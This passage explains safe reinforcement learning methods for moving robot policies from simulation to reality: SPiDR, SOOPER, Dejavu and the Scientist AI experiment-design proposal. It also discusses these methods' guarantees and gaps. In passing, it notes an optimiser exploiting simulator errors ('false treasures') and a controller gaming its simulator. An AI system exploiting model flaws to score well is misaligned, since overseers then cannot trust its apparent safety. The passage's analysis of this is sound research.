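Besides averaging, another problem is that the simulators can all agree and all be slightly wrong. *SPiDR* (Qu et al., 2025) constructs an example in which the agent chooses between two actions, and either may lead to a state that is both rewarding and harmful. In every simulator, the first action leads there 60% of the time and the second 50%. The real figures are 70% and 60%, and the cost limit allows 60%. Training picks the first action because it earns more reward and appears to be within the limit, but the resulting policy is unsafe in reality because 70% exceeds the limit. The paper shows that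 an example like this exists however small the simulators' error is.

### A penalty for disagreement

SPiDR's remedy is pessimism, based on a relative of the compounding-error bound from the Doom section. Let $g$ again be the discount, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the expected remaining cost can change as the state changes. Let $D$ be the distance between the simulated and real next states, meaning how far the simulated outcomes would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. Then

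$$C_{\text{real}} \;\le\; C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{gL}{1-g}\,\mathbb{E}[D],$$

where $C_{\text{sim}}$ is the average simulated cost and the expectation is over the situations that the policy visits in simulation. If the engineer knew $D$, training could add the last term to the cost and keep the total within the limit. But $D$ depends on the real environment, which the agent hasn't yet entered. SPiDR therefore uses the simulators' disagreement as a substitute:

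$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\,v(s,a), \qquad v(s,a) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

Here $n$ simulators each predict the next state $s'$ after the same action, $j$ runs over the numbers that describe the state, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The rest of the training stays the same, so engineers can add the penalty to an existing system.

Suppose the tray robot has three simulators, with low, medium and high friction. If it accelerates hard, they predict that the tray will tilt by 2, 5 and 8 degrees at the next step. If it accelerates gently, they predict 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 degrees. They agree about everything else. The tray tips at 10 degrees, so none of them predicts a spill and the ordinary cost is zero either way. The disagreement is

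$$v_{\text{hard}} = \frac{(-3)^2 + 0^2 + 3^2}{3} = 6, \qquad v_{\text{gentle}} = \frac{(-0.3)^2 + 0^2 + 0.3^2}{3} = 0.06.$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, a hard acceleration has a cost of 0.3 and a gentle one has a cost of 0.003. If the cost limit is 1 per run, the robot can make three hard accelerations or more than 300 gentle ones (ignoring the discount).

A simpler alternative is to lower the cost limit during training. When As and colleagues tried this on a real remote-controlled race car, it exceeded the original limit even with the training limit set to zero. The training algorithm couldn't find a policy with no cost. A lower limit also doesn't account for where the simulator is unreliable, whereas the penalty applies mainly where the outcome is uncertain.

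### What the guarantee assumes

If a policy's penalised cost is within the limit in simulation, its real expected cost is guaranteed to be within the limit too, from the first run. This guarantee requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error term in the bound at every state and action, even for the least accurate simulator. It also requires the expected remaining cost to change smoothly with the state.

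The proof that disagreement is a large enough penalty also assumes that the possible states lie in a bounded region, that the simulators' predictions always differ by some minimum amount, and that the real environment behaves much like the average of the randomised simulators. The last assumption is strong because the proof's measure of the difference between the two becomes infinite if something can happen in reality that has no chance of happening in the simulators.

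The magnetic catch from the first section violates these assumptions. If the catch holds at every speed in every simulator, they all predict that the tray will stay still at 1.5 m/s. Their disagreement is then zero, and multiplying it by a larger $\lambda$ still gives zero.

### A race car and a robot dog

On the real race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it in reality. SPiDR's policies stayed within the limit on both robots. The car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, and the researchers ran five trials per policy. For the Go1, they counted a cost of 1 whenever a joint entered the outer part of its range, and ran ten trials per policy. With SPiDR, the Go1 followed its commands about as well as with plain domain randomisation, and the car performed better because the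 less cautious policies often overshot the target.

Plain domain randomisation broke the limit in all six simulator-to-simulator tests, while SPiDR never did. Most of these tests changed something that training had held fixed, such as the length of a pole that the agent had to swing upright. For the simulated race car, the training simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground. Widening the randomised throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't make domain randomisation safe in that test.

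The penalty can therefore help even when the true environment lies outside the randomised range. This is probably because an outcome that is sensitive to the quantities the engineer varied is often sensitive to the ones left out too. In the pole task, the simulators disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright, where a small push determines which way it falls. The magnetic catch is an exception to this tendency.

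The weight $\lambda$ also needs tuning, partly on the real robot. As and colleagues recommend first choosing a range in which the penalty is about as large as the ordinary cost. The engineer then tries the largest value on the real system and lowers it until the measured cost is close to the limit. If the first value is large enough, the early trials are safe and the later ones only improve performance. But the engineer has to use prior knowledge of the simulator's accuracy to judge whether that value is large enough, and each reduction brings the robot closer to the limit. Choosing a value without real trials would require some other check on the finished policy, such as the statistical test in the next section.

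### Exploring with a fallback

SPiDR's policy doesn't learn from real experience. To improve it, the agent has to visit states that its model predicts poorly, without exceeding the cost limit. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two phases. For a fixed number of runs, the agent seeks out the states where its world model is most uncertain, choosing only policies that would meet the cost limit under every model consistent with the data. It then maximises reward under the same restriction. In ten-run tests on a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart with a pole, ActSafe incurred no cost, while a version without this pessimism about cost did. Its tests with camera images, however, began with 200,000 steps of data collection during which nothing enforced the limit. The agent also ignores its task throughout the first phase.

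SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, explores while doing the task. It has a cautious policy, an exploring policy and a world model made up of several neural networks, whose disagreement $u(s,a)$ measures the model's uncertainty. Before each real action, it estimates what would happen if the agent took that action and then followed the cautious policy for the rest of the run:

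$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0} g^k\big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,u(s_k,a_k)\big)\Big].$$

The sum starts at the current state with the proposed action. The estimate is pessimistic because uncertainty adds to the cost at every step. The approval rule at step $t$ adds the estimate to the cost that the agent has already incurred in this run, $c_{<t}$, and compares the total with the limit $d$:

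$$c_{<t} + g^t\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

If the total is below the limit, the exploring policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over and, in the version the proof covers, stays in control until the end of the run.

For example, take a limit of 5 and ignore the discount. The agent has incurred a cost of 2.0, and the estimate for its next action is 2.5. The total is 4.5, so the action goes ahead, and it costs 0.3. The estimate for the following action is 3.0, which would bring the total to 5.3, so the cautious policy takes over. The earlier estimate already included the cautious policy's remaining cost, $2.5 - 0.3 = 2.2$, so the run should end at about 4.5. The agent takes an exploratory step only if it can still switch to the cautious policy afterwards and stay within the limit.

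The exploring policy learns in imagined rollouts. It earns the task reward plus a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, even though the approval rule penalizes uncertainty. An imagined rollout ends when the rule would hand control to the cautious policy, and the exploring policy then receives a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback wherever it can safely earn more. The agent retrains the world model after each real run. As uncertainty falls, the penalty shrinks, and the rule allows actions it previously blocked.

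### What the theorem says

SOOPER's theorem assumes that the environment's random noise follows a normal distribution, and that the rewards, costs and next states change smoothly with the state and action, at known maximum rates. The environment must be simple enough that data about some situations is informative about others. The model's error bars must contain the true values everywhere, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Finally, the cautious policy must meet the cost limit in every environment consistent with the designer's initial knowledge, and its cost from every state must be no higher than the best safe policy's.

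The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost is within the limit in every run, and that the total shortfall in reward compared with the best safe policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs, multiplied by a factor that depends on how much there is to learn about the environment. If that factor grows slowly, 100 times as many runs produce roughly 10 times the total shortfall, so the average shortfall per run falls by a factor of about 10. ActSafe's theorem guarantees only that the policy is good at the end.

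### Risks that the agent survives

The safety argument works if each action has a nearly certain outcome. When outcomes depend heavily on chance, the proof has a gap, because the running total includes harm that occurred but not risks the agent took and survived.

Suppose a robot drives beside a ledge with a cost limit of 5. A fall costs 100, each step beside the ledge carries a 4% chance of falling, and the cautious policy would steer away at no cost. The approval rule calculates $0 + 0.04 \times 100 = 4$ and lets the step go ahead. If the robot doesn't fall, its running total is still zero, so the rule approves the next step too. The chance of a fall within ten steps is

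$$1 - 0.96^{10} \approx 34\%,$$

and the expected cost is about 34, nearly seven times the limit, even though the model is exactly right.

The proof bounds the expected cost of falling back at a step fixed in advance. But the agent falls back when something has gone wrong, and the remaining cost is then higher than average. A designer could close this gap by counting the expected harm added by each approved action against the agent's limit, whether or not the harm occurs. The first step beside the ledge would then add 4 to the total, and the rule would block the second because it would bring the total to 8.

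The gap didn't show up in the published tests with added noise. The researchers randomly disturbed every action by up to a quarter of its maximum size, and the average cost stayed within the limit on all the tasks. Most of those tasks involve small, frequent costs, such as a joint moving too fast, which the running total captures. The gap matters most for rare, severe accidents. SOOPER's limit is also on expected cost, and the paper leaves limits on the probability of reaching particular states to future work.

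### SOOPER's experiments

The main tests moved policies from one simulator to another with different physics, on five tasks that included a walking humanoid and the race car. Every method started from the same cautious policies, which SPiDR supplied. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds and measured costs over batches of 128 runs. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it also improved on the cautious policy at least as much as any other method that stayed within the limit.

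In further simulated tests, the cautious policy helped the agent learn both as a starting point and as a fallback. In one test, the agent had to reach a smaller target than the one the cautious policy had trained on. An exploring policy that started from scratch, with the cautious policy only as a fallback, failed to learn the task within 200 runs, while one that started as a copy of the cautious policy succeeded. When the fallback was a hand-written braking rule instead, the agent stayed within the limit but learned more slowly.

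The hardware test used a real race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator, and the car then learned from its own driving. Over five repetitions, it ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. In a second version, the cautious policy came from about ten minutes of recorded real driving, and the car again improved while staying within the limit.

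This is good evidence that a robot can improve through real trials without exceeding a limit on average cost. It is weaker evidence for using SPiDR and SOOPER together, because the paper names SPiDR as the source of the cautious policies only for the simulator-to-simulator tests. The hardware tests also used only one small car on one task, and averages over five repetitions can hide individual bad runs.

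### How much caution, and from where?

SOOPER's theorem specifies how large the uncertainty penalty should be, but the figure can be impractical. With a discount of 0.99, four numbers describing the state, a noise level of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, the formula gives

$$\lambda = \frac{0.99}{0.01} \times (1+\sqrt{4}) \times \frac{1}{0.1} = 2970.$$

An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 3 to the cost of every step, and a limit of 5 would rule out almost any exploration. In their experiments, the researchers tune the weight. On a pole-swinging task, higher values kept the cost within the limit more reliably, while lower ones gave better performance. The exploration bonus also needs tuning. If it is too small, the agent never extends its range of safe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent keeps exploring and does its task less well.

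A later method from the same group is meant to address both problems. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) write that methods such as ActSafe and SOOPER are often too conservative and need careful tuning. Their method samples a set of complete models that fit the data and requires the policy to stay within the limit in each one. It has no exploration bonus, and explores only when running the policy with the highest expected reward wouldn't provide enough information. The number of models needed for the guarantee can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, though Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice. They too assume that a safe policy is available at the start.

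The fallback is also hard to guarantee in states that only the exploring policy reaches. A cautious driving policy has trained mostly in situations that cautious driving leads to. The exploring policy might hand over the car halfway round a bend at twice the usual speed, where the cautious policy's steering could make things worse. If the cautious policy avoids a crash but is less safe in such states than the best safe policy, SOOPER may end up with a worse final policy, limited to behaviour from which it can safely fall back. If the cautious policy would crash, safety depends on the approval rule predicting this one step earlier, using a world model with little data about fast cornering. The uncertainty penalty helps if the model's networks make different predictions there, but they can also all make the same wrong prediction, as they did about the slippery zone in the section on safety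 filters.

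## Testing a simulated policy before it ever acts: Dejavu

SPiDR and SOOPER can both approve something dangerous if their models are all wrong in the same way. Dejavu, which Tangri and Calliess published in November 2026, does not use the simulator in its approval rule. The agent trains a new policy in simulation, and this policy replaces the current one only if real data show with high confidence that its expected cost is within the limit. All of the data come from the current policy, which the operator already trusts, so the new policy is tested before it acts in the real world.

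Tangri and Calliess call the trusted policy the *baseline* and its proposed replacement the *candidate*. The test works the same way wherever the candidate comes from. For example, the candidate could come from SPiDR, and passing the test would then show that the engineer had set the penalty for disagreement high enough.

### Reweighting the baseline's records

Researchers can use records of one policy to estimate how much harm another would cause, because both act in the same environment and differ only in how often they choose each action. In a task with a single step, for example, the baseline might take a risky action 10% of the time and the candidate 30%. In 1,000 real runs, the baseline takes the risky action 100 times, and 20 of those runs end in harm, as do 9 of the other 900. If each harmful run counts as 1, the baseline's average harm is 0.029 per run.

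The candidate would take the risky action three times as often, so each risky run counts 0.3/0.1 = 3 times. Each of the other runs counts 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 times. The estimate of the candidate's cost is

$$\frac{20 \times 3 + 9 \times \frac{0.7}{0.9}}{1000} = 0.067.$$

This method is called *importance weighting*. A direct calculation gives the same answer, since 30% of the candidate's runs would be risky, with harm in 20% of them, and 70% would be ordinary, with harm in 1%.

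In a task with many steps, the weights multiply. If $\pi$ is the baseline, $\pi'$ the candidate and $g$ the discount, the weighted cost of a run is

$$X = \sum_t g^t\, w_t\, c_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi'(a_0\mid s_0)}{\pi(a_0\mid s_0)} \times \dots \times \frac{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The average of $X$ over many baseline runs approaches the candidate's expected cost. The environment's probabilities, such as the chance that a wheel slips, are the same for both policies and cancel out, so nobody has to know them. Both policies are programs that give a probability for every action, so the weights are exact.

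Multiplying many ratios can produce very large weights. Ten risky actions in a row would give a run a weight of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, and that one run could dominate the average. Dejavu therefore caps the total weight, at about 2.7 in the published experiments. It also adds the largest cost that could follow after a recording ends. This addition is about 0.004 for a run of 1,000 steps with a discount of 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step.

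The cap makes the test possible but can make a candidate look safer than it is. In the one-step example, it would lower the weight of a risky run from 3 to 2.7, and the estimate from 0.067 to 0.061. If the cost limit were 0.065, the estimate for this unsafe candidate would settle below the limit, however many runs the operator collected. Without a cap, the weights average exactly 1, so the drop below 1, to 0.97 in this example, shows how much weight the cap has removed.

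### A bound that stays valid however often the operator checks it

The estimate also depends on chance, so Dejavu needs an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true cost is unlikely to exceed. An ordinary 95% bound is valid if the operator checks the results once, at a sample size fixed in advance. An operator who checks after every 32 runs and stops at the first favourable result has many chances to get lucky, so the error rate rises above 5%.

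Dejavu uses a bound from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020). A statistician starts with one unit of money and bets repeatedly against the claim that the average is some number $m$. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the money doesn't grow on average. The chance that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, so the statistician can reject $m$ if it does. This limit holds however long the betting continues, so the bound is valid at every moment.

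Dejavu bets that the candidate costs less than the limit. It first rescales the weighted costs so that the largest possible value is 1. If the rescaled limit is $m$ and a run has a rescaled cost of $Y$, the money changes by a factor of

$$1 + b\,(m - Y),$$

where $b$ is the size of the bet, which Dejavu chooses before seeing the run. Suppose $m$ is 0.1 and the allowed error is 0.0375, so the money has to reach about 26.7. With the largest bet that Dejavu permits, a run without any cost increases the money by 5.6%, and a run with the highest possible cost halves it. A candidate with no observed cost would pass after 61 runs. One run at maximum cost would set it back by about 13 runs.

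The approval rule in its usual form is

$$U_n + c_{\text{late}} \le d,$$

where $U_n$ is the upper bound after $n$ runs, $c_{\text{late}}$ is the allowance for cost after the recording ends, and $d$ is the cost limit. If a candidate fails, the operator collects another batch of baseline runs and checks again. Testing stops when the candidate passes, when the data allowance runs out, or when a second calculation shows that the candidate is unlikely to pass in the runs that remain. A mistake in that last calculation can discard a good candidate but can't approve a bad one.

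*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) and *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) had already developed bounds of this kind for one-step decisions. Tangri and Calliess extend them to tasks with many steps.

### From one test to a lifetime of tests

Testing a policy on another policy's records is an older idea. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) derived a lower bound on a new policy's expected reward without running it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same researchers, used such bounds to decide whether to deploy a policy. Their method uses a fifth of the records to search for a candidate and keeps the rest for a single test, because testing two candidates on the same records could double the chance of wrongly approving one. On a standard task with a simulated car on a hill, the version with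 an exact guarantee found an improvement from 900 runs. Versions using statistical approximations needed far fewer.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the same pattern to a language model that writes $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. The method raises $N$ above 1 only if a lower bound on the improvement is positive. Its guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples.

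The 2015 guarantee covers one test at a time, but a system that keeps improving will run many. The paper originally gave the chance of approving at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds as at most $2\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance of error allowed in each round. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$. If $\delta$ is 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

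Dejavu instead fixes a total error for all the tests it will ever run and divides it among them. With a total of 0.075, the simplest schedule gives

$$0.0375 + 0.0125 + 0.00625 + 0.00375 + \dots = 0.075,$$

where test number $k$ receives $0.075/(k(k+1))$. The sum never exceeds 0.075, however many tests follow.

The drawback is that later tests become stricter. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) describes the same problem in clinical trials, where treatments tested later have less chance of showing an effect. For Dejavu, the number of runs required rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the allowed error. The candidate with no observed cost, which needed 61 runs in the first test, would need 135 in the tenth and 219 in the hundredth.

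Dejavu also recycles error allowances, using a procedure from *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019). When a candidate passes its test, the allowance for that test is reused for the next candidate. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, which concerns only whether an unsafe policy is ever deployed. If the promoted candidate was safe, its test made no error and the allowance is still available. If it was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and further errors make no difference to it.

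Dejavu holds half of the first share in reserve in case the first candidate fails, so the first test has an allowance of 0.01875. If that candidate passes, the next test has about 0.027. In an unbroken series of promotions, the allowance approaches 0.048. After a refusal, Dejavu scores the next candidate on the same records, and the operator collects more only if that candidate also fails. After a promotion, the new baseline starts collecting its own records.

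### What the theorem assumes

The theorem says that the probability of ever deploying a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit is at most the total error allowance plus the chance that the initial policy was unsafe. In the experiments, these were 0.075 and 0.025, so every deployed policy should be safe with a probability of at least 90%, over an unlimited number of updates. The theorem assumes that:

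- the cost of each step lies between zero and a known maximum;
- no weight ever exceeds the cap, which also means that the candidate takes no action that the baseline never takes;
- nobody uses the current baseline's real data or test results to train or choose a candidate;
- the initial policy is safe, either by construction or because it passed a test on its own real runs;
- the real runs are independent, start from the same distribution of states and follow the same dynamics throughout.

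The ban on training with current data interrupts the loop described in the first section, in which each real result corrects the simulator before the next proposal. If an engineer corrected the simulator with the current baseline's records and then used Dejavu to test the resulting policy on them, the test would rely on data that had already shaped the policy. Records from earlier baselines are still allowed because Dejavu no longer tests anything on them. The simulator can therefore improve after each promotion, but not while candidates keep failing.

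### A poor simulator costs data

None of these assumptions concerns the simulator's accuracy. A bad simulator produces bad candidates, and the test refuses them or takes longer to approve them. The important quantity is the *slack* $s$, which is roughly the cost limit minus the candidate's real expected cost. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the weighted cost from run to run, and let $\Gamma$ be the largest possible weighted cost minus the limit. If the limit is small compared with that largest cost, the average number of runs before a promotion is at least roughly

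$$2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} \times \max\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2},\ \frac{\Gamma}{s}\Big).$$

One of the published tasks had a cost limit of 5, and its settings make $\Gamma$ about 267. In the first test, a candidate with a real cost of 3 would need at least about 1,060 runs on average, one with a cost of 4 at least 2,120, and one with a cost of 4.5 at least 4,240. Each test could add no more than 1,024 runs, so Dejavu would refuse many safe candidates.

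If the simulator is optimistic, the real slack is smaller than predicted. If it predicts a cost of 3 and the real cost is 4.5, the operator needs four times as many runs as expected. If the real cost is 6, the slack is negative, and the candidate won't be approved however much data the operator collects, except through the small allowed error. The compounding-error bound from the Doom section limits how much slack a given simulator error can remove. An engineer can compensate by training the candidate to a stricter limit in simulation.

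A few heavily weighted runs can give the estimate high variance and make it unreliable. Dejavu's training therefore penalises candidates for departing from the baseline, which keeps the weights close to 1. As a result, each promotion can change the policy only a little.

### Three benchmarks and four methods

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks. In the first, a simulated two-legged runner should go fast but is penalized for exceeding 3.21 m/s. In the second, a robot has to reach a goal without entering any of 16 hazard regions. In the third, an agent has to cross a four-by-four grid with icy tiles. In every task, the "real" environment was also a simulator, with different settings from the one used for training. For example, the runner's motors were 10% to 30% stronger in the "real" environment, so it could break the speed limit more easily than in training.

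The researchers repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds and compared four methods that started from the same safe policy.

| Method | How it chooses policies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Trains in simulation, tests on the baseline's real data | Stayed within the error allowance, with the most reward among the safe methods |
| SPiDR | Trains in simulation with a penalty for disagreement, deploys without a test | Stayed safe, with less reward than Dejavu |
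| High-confidence policy improvement | Trains and tests on separate parts of the baseline's real data | Stayed safe but hardly improved |
| Constrained policy optimization | Learns directly in the "real" environment | Earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit |

SPiDR's result came after the researchers tuned its penalty weight for each task. They tried four or five weights, each on three versions of the "real" environment, and chose one 50 times as large for the icy grid as for the other two tasks. On a physical robot, some of those trials could have been unsafe. Dejavu used the same cap and the same penalty for departing from the baseline on all three tasks.

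SPiDR, however, used no real data apart from this tuning. Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million real steps on the runner, 8.7 million on the hazard task and 0.8 million on the grid. At 60 decisions a second, the rate of SOOPER's race car, 9.6 million steps would take about 44 hours of continuous driving. A warehouse robot that works all day would produce this much data through its normal work, but it is a lot for a laboratory robot.

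The theorem also assumes that the cap is never applied, but it was applied in these experiments. The capped weights averaged 0.98 on the grid, 0.92 on the hazard task and only 0.80 on the runner. Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how far the cap can lower the estimated cost. If the average weight were 0.80 at every step, that bound would be about 20, four times the runner's cost limit. This worst case assumes that all the missing weight falls on steps with the highest possible cost. Because the cap was applied, the theorem doesn't strictly cover these experiments, and the evidence for safety on the runner comes from the costs the researchers measured afterwards, in separate test runs of every deployed policy.

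### Actions that the baseline never takes

In the one-step example, suppose the baseline never takes the risky action. The records then contain only ordinary runs, each with a weight of 0.7. If 1% of them end in harm, the estimated cost of the candidate is 0.007, but its real cost is 0.067. Thomas and colleagues noted in 2015 that importance weighting gives underestimates when the new policy takes actions that the old one doesn't. They were estimating reward, so the error was a cautious one, but underestimating cost can make a dangerous policy look safe.

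The theorem's assumptions exclude this case, and the average weight of 0.7 would reveal it. But no analysis can fill the gap in the records, as Parikh and colleagues proved for untried actions in general. If a baseline always does the same thing in the same situation, its records can't be used to evaluate a candidate that acts differently. Dejavu therefore needs a baseline that varies its actions at random and sometimes does some of what the candidate would do. This means the baseline still explores in the real world, in small amounts, but the operator has already accepted its total risk.

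A sequence of promotions can extend the range gradually. If the tray robot's baseline usually drives at 1.0 m/s and occasionally at 1.1, a candidate that drives at 1.1 more often and occasionally at 1.2 could pass, provided the baseline has also driven at 1.2 now and then. But if no baseline ever exceeds 1.3 m/s, the records contain nothing about what happens at 1.5.

### Disasters too rare for the records

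Dejavu limits expected cost, which a rare disaster may barely change. Suppose a policy has an ordinary cost of 3 per run and wrecks the robot once in 1,000 runs, at a cost of 100. Its expected cost is about 3.1, well within a limit of 5. The designer could give a wreck a much higher cost, but that also raises the largest possible weighted cost, which increases the amount of data needed. Raising the maximum cost per step from 1 to 1,000 would multiply the minimum number of runs by about 1,000 for the same slack.

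Better statistics can't avoid this, because a short record without disasters is weak evidence that they are rare. If a disaster has probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after $n$ trials without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. To show that a disaster happens less than once in a million trials, an operator needs about three million trials without one.

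Those are trials of the policy itself, and testing a candidate policy on a baseline's records can take more. If only the risky action can lead to the disaster, and the baseline takes that action a third as often as the candidate would, the operator needs about nine million baseline trials.

RAND, an American research institute, made a similar calculation for self-driving cars. Road accidents in the United States kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to a passage quoted in Smith's *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (2018). That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by September 2026, according to a report linked in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving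 Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). A large company can therefore collect data on this scale, but only after its cars are on the road, and the rule holds only if the same driving policy covers all the miles.

The rule also limits what Dejavu's own experiments can prove. Even if none of the 20 seeds had deployed an unsafe policy, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 14%, above the 10% that the theorem allows.

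### When the environment changes

The weights correct for differences between two policies, but not for changes in the environment. If the tray robot collects its records on a dry floor and the cleaners then switch to a more slippery polish, a speed that was safe only on the old floor may pass the test. The current baseline may also have become unsafe. The guarantee lasts for the lifetime of the system only if the environment stays the same. Tangri and Calliess list this as a limitation. They also note that the method needs separate runs that each start afresh, while many real systems operate continuously. Thomas and colleagues gave a similar warning about changing conditions for their own method, and noted that companies often retrain daily the policies that select advertisements for this reason.

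An operator could keep running the betting test on the baseline's recent costs, much as Dejavu tests its initial policy. The test would detect a change only after costs had begun to be affected, which may be soon enough when the risk is a spilled drink but too late when it is a collision.

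## Designing experiments from simulated outcomes: the Scientist AI proposal

The robots in the previous sections learn mostly while doing a task, but a scientist may run an experiment only to learn from its result. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would design such experiments and leave people to carry them out. It would be *non-agentic*, meaning it would explain observations and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own.

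The system would have two main parts. A world model would generate theories that explain the data and give each one a probability. An inference machine, a neural network trained on samples from the world model, would answer questions such as how likely an outcome is given a particular theory and experiment.

The research cycle starts with the data collected so far and the probabilities of the theories that might explain them. A generator proposes experiments whose results would help tell these theories apart. The system estimates each experiment's probability of doing harm and rejects those whose probability is above a threshold. Only the remaining proposals pass from simulation to the real world, where people run the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle starts again.

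### How much an experiment should reveal

Let $\theta$ be the true theory, $e$ an experiment and $o$ its outcome. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if one theory is certain and 1 if two theories are equally likely. The information gain is the entropy now minus the entropy expected after the experiment:

$$I(e) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_o\big[H(\theta \mid o, e)\big].$$

Choosing experiments by a measure like this is called Bayesian experimental design.

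Suppose two theories about why a type of battery overheats are equally likely. Experiment A charges a battery until it fails, which shows for certain which theory is right but has a 0.05 probability of starting a fire. Experiment B measures the temperature during a normal charge. It identifies the right theory 90% of the time and has a 0.0005 probability of starting a fire.

A gains 1 bit, because it removes all the uncertainty. After B, the theory that the result favours has a probability of 0.9, so the remaining entropy is

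$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47,$$

and B gains 0.53 bits. If the limit on the probability of harm is 0.001, only B is allowed.

The researchers could run B twice. If the errors are independent, the two results agree 82% of the time, and the theory they favour has a probability of 98.8%. Otherwise the results cancel out and the odds are even again. On average, the researchers gain 0.74 bits from the two runs, leaving 0.26 bits of uncertainty. The combined probability of harm is just under 0.001. If the limit applies to the whole series, the researchers have to stop there. If it applies to each experiment separately, they could run B 100 times, and the total probability of a fire would be about 5%, the same as for the forbidden experiment A.

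The 2025 proposal applies the threshold to a single action. A research programme would also need a limit on total harm, divided among its experiments much as Dejavu divides its error allowance among tests.

### Training on imagined outcomes

Calculating the information gain exactly would mean going through every theory and every outcome for each possible experiment. Bengio and colleagues would instead train a neural network to estimate it, using examples generated in three steps:

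1. Sample a candidate experiment from an exploratory version of the generator.
2. Sample a theory that is relevant to the experiment, according to the theories' current probabilities.
3. Sample an outcome, assuming that the theory is true and that somebody performs the experiment.

The network's target for each example is the logarithm of a ratio,

$$\log_2\frac{p(o \mid \theta, e)}{p(o \mid e)},$$

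which compares the outcome's probability under the sampled theory with its average probability over all theories. For experiment B, the outcome fits the sampled theory 90% of the time, and the target is then $\log_2(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.85$. The other 10% of the time it is $\log_2(0.1/0.5) \approx -2.32$. The average is $0.9 \times 0.85 - 0.1 \times 2.32 \approx 0.53$ bits, as before. A network that learns to predict the average target has therefore learned the information gain, though each example contains only one imagined outcome.

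The estimates are then used to train the generator, a GFlowNet, which is a kind of network that learns to propose varied options and to propose high-scoring ones more often. If it proposed experiments in proportion to their information gain, it would propose A 65% of the time and B 35%. This variety matters because the proposals then go through a harm check. A generator that always proposed the most informative experiment would propose only A, and the check would reject it every time.

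The generator could also learn to exploit errors in the estimates, as the Doom controller exploited its simulator. Bengio and colleagues warn that optimising in an overconfident world model leads to "false treasures" that don't exist in reality. To prevent this, they propose that the world model keep many theories, each with a suitable probability, instead of only the one that fits best.

This works only for theories that the system has found. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, because nobody can be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. The researchers suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least doesn't overlook a known one. If no theory in the set mentions a certain flaw in the battery, the system's estimates will include neither the value of testing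 for the flaw nor the danger of triggering it.

### When averaging hides a danger

Suppose an experiment is harmless according to a theory with a probability of 99.5%. According to a rival theory, with a probability of 0.5%, it has a 10% chance of doing harm. The average probability of harm is

$$0.995 \times 0 + 0.005 \times 0.1 = 0.0005,$$

which is within the limit of 0.001. But if the rival theory is true, the real probability of harm is 100 times the limit.

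If 0.5% is the right probability for the rival theory, averaging gives the right probability of harm, 0.0005, given what anyone knows. But the 0.5% depends on the probabilities the system started with and on a neural network's approximations. A designer may also want the limit to hold whichever theory turns out to be true.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derived a more cautious rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. They imagine a committee whose members each hold a different theory. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could overrule that member, whereas the committee's highest estimate of harm is never too low. But a single far-fetched theory could then block everything, so the rule considers only plausible ones. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability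 of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound on harm is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

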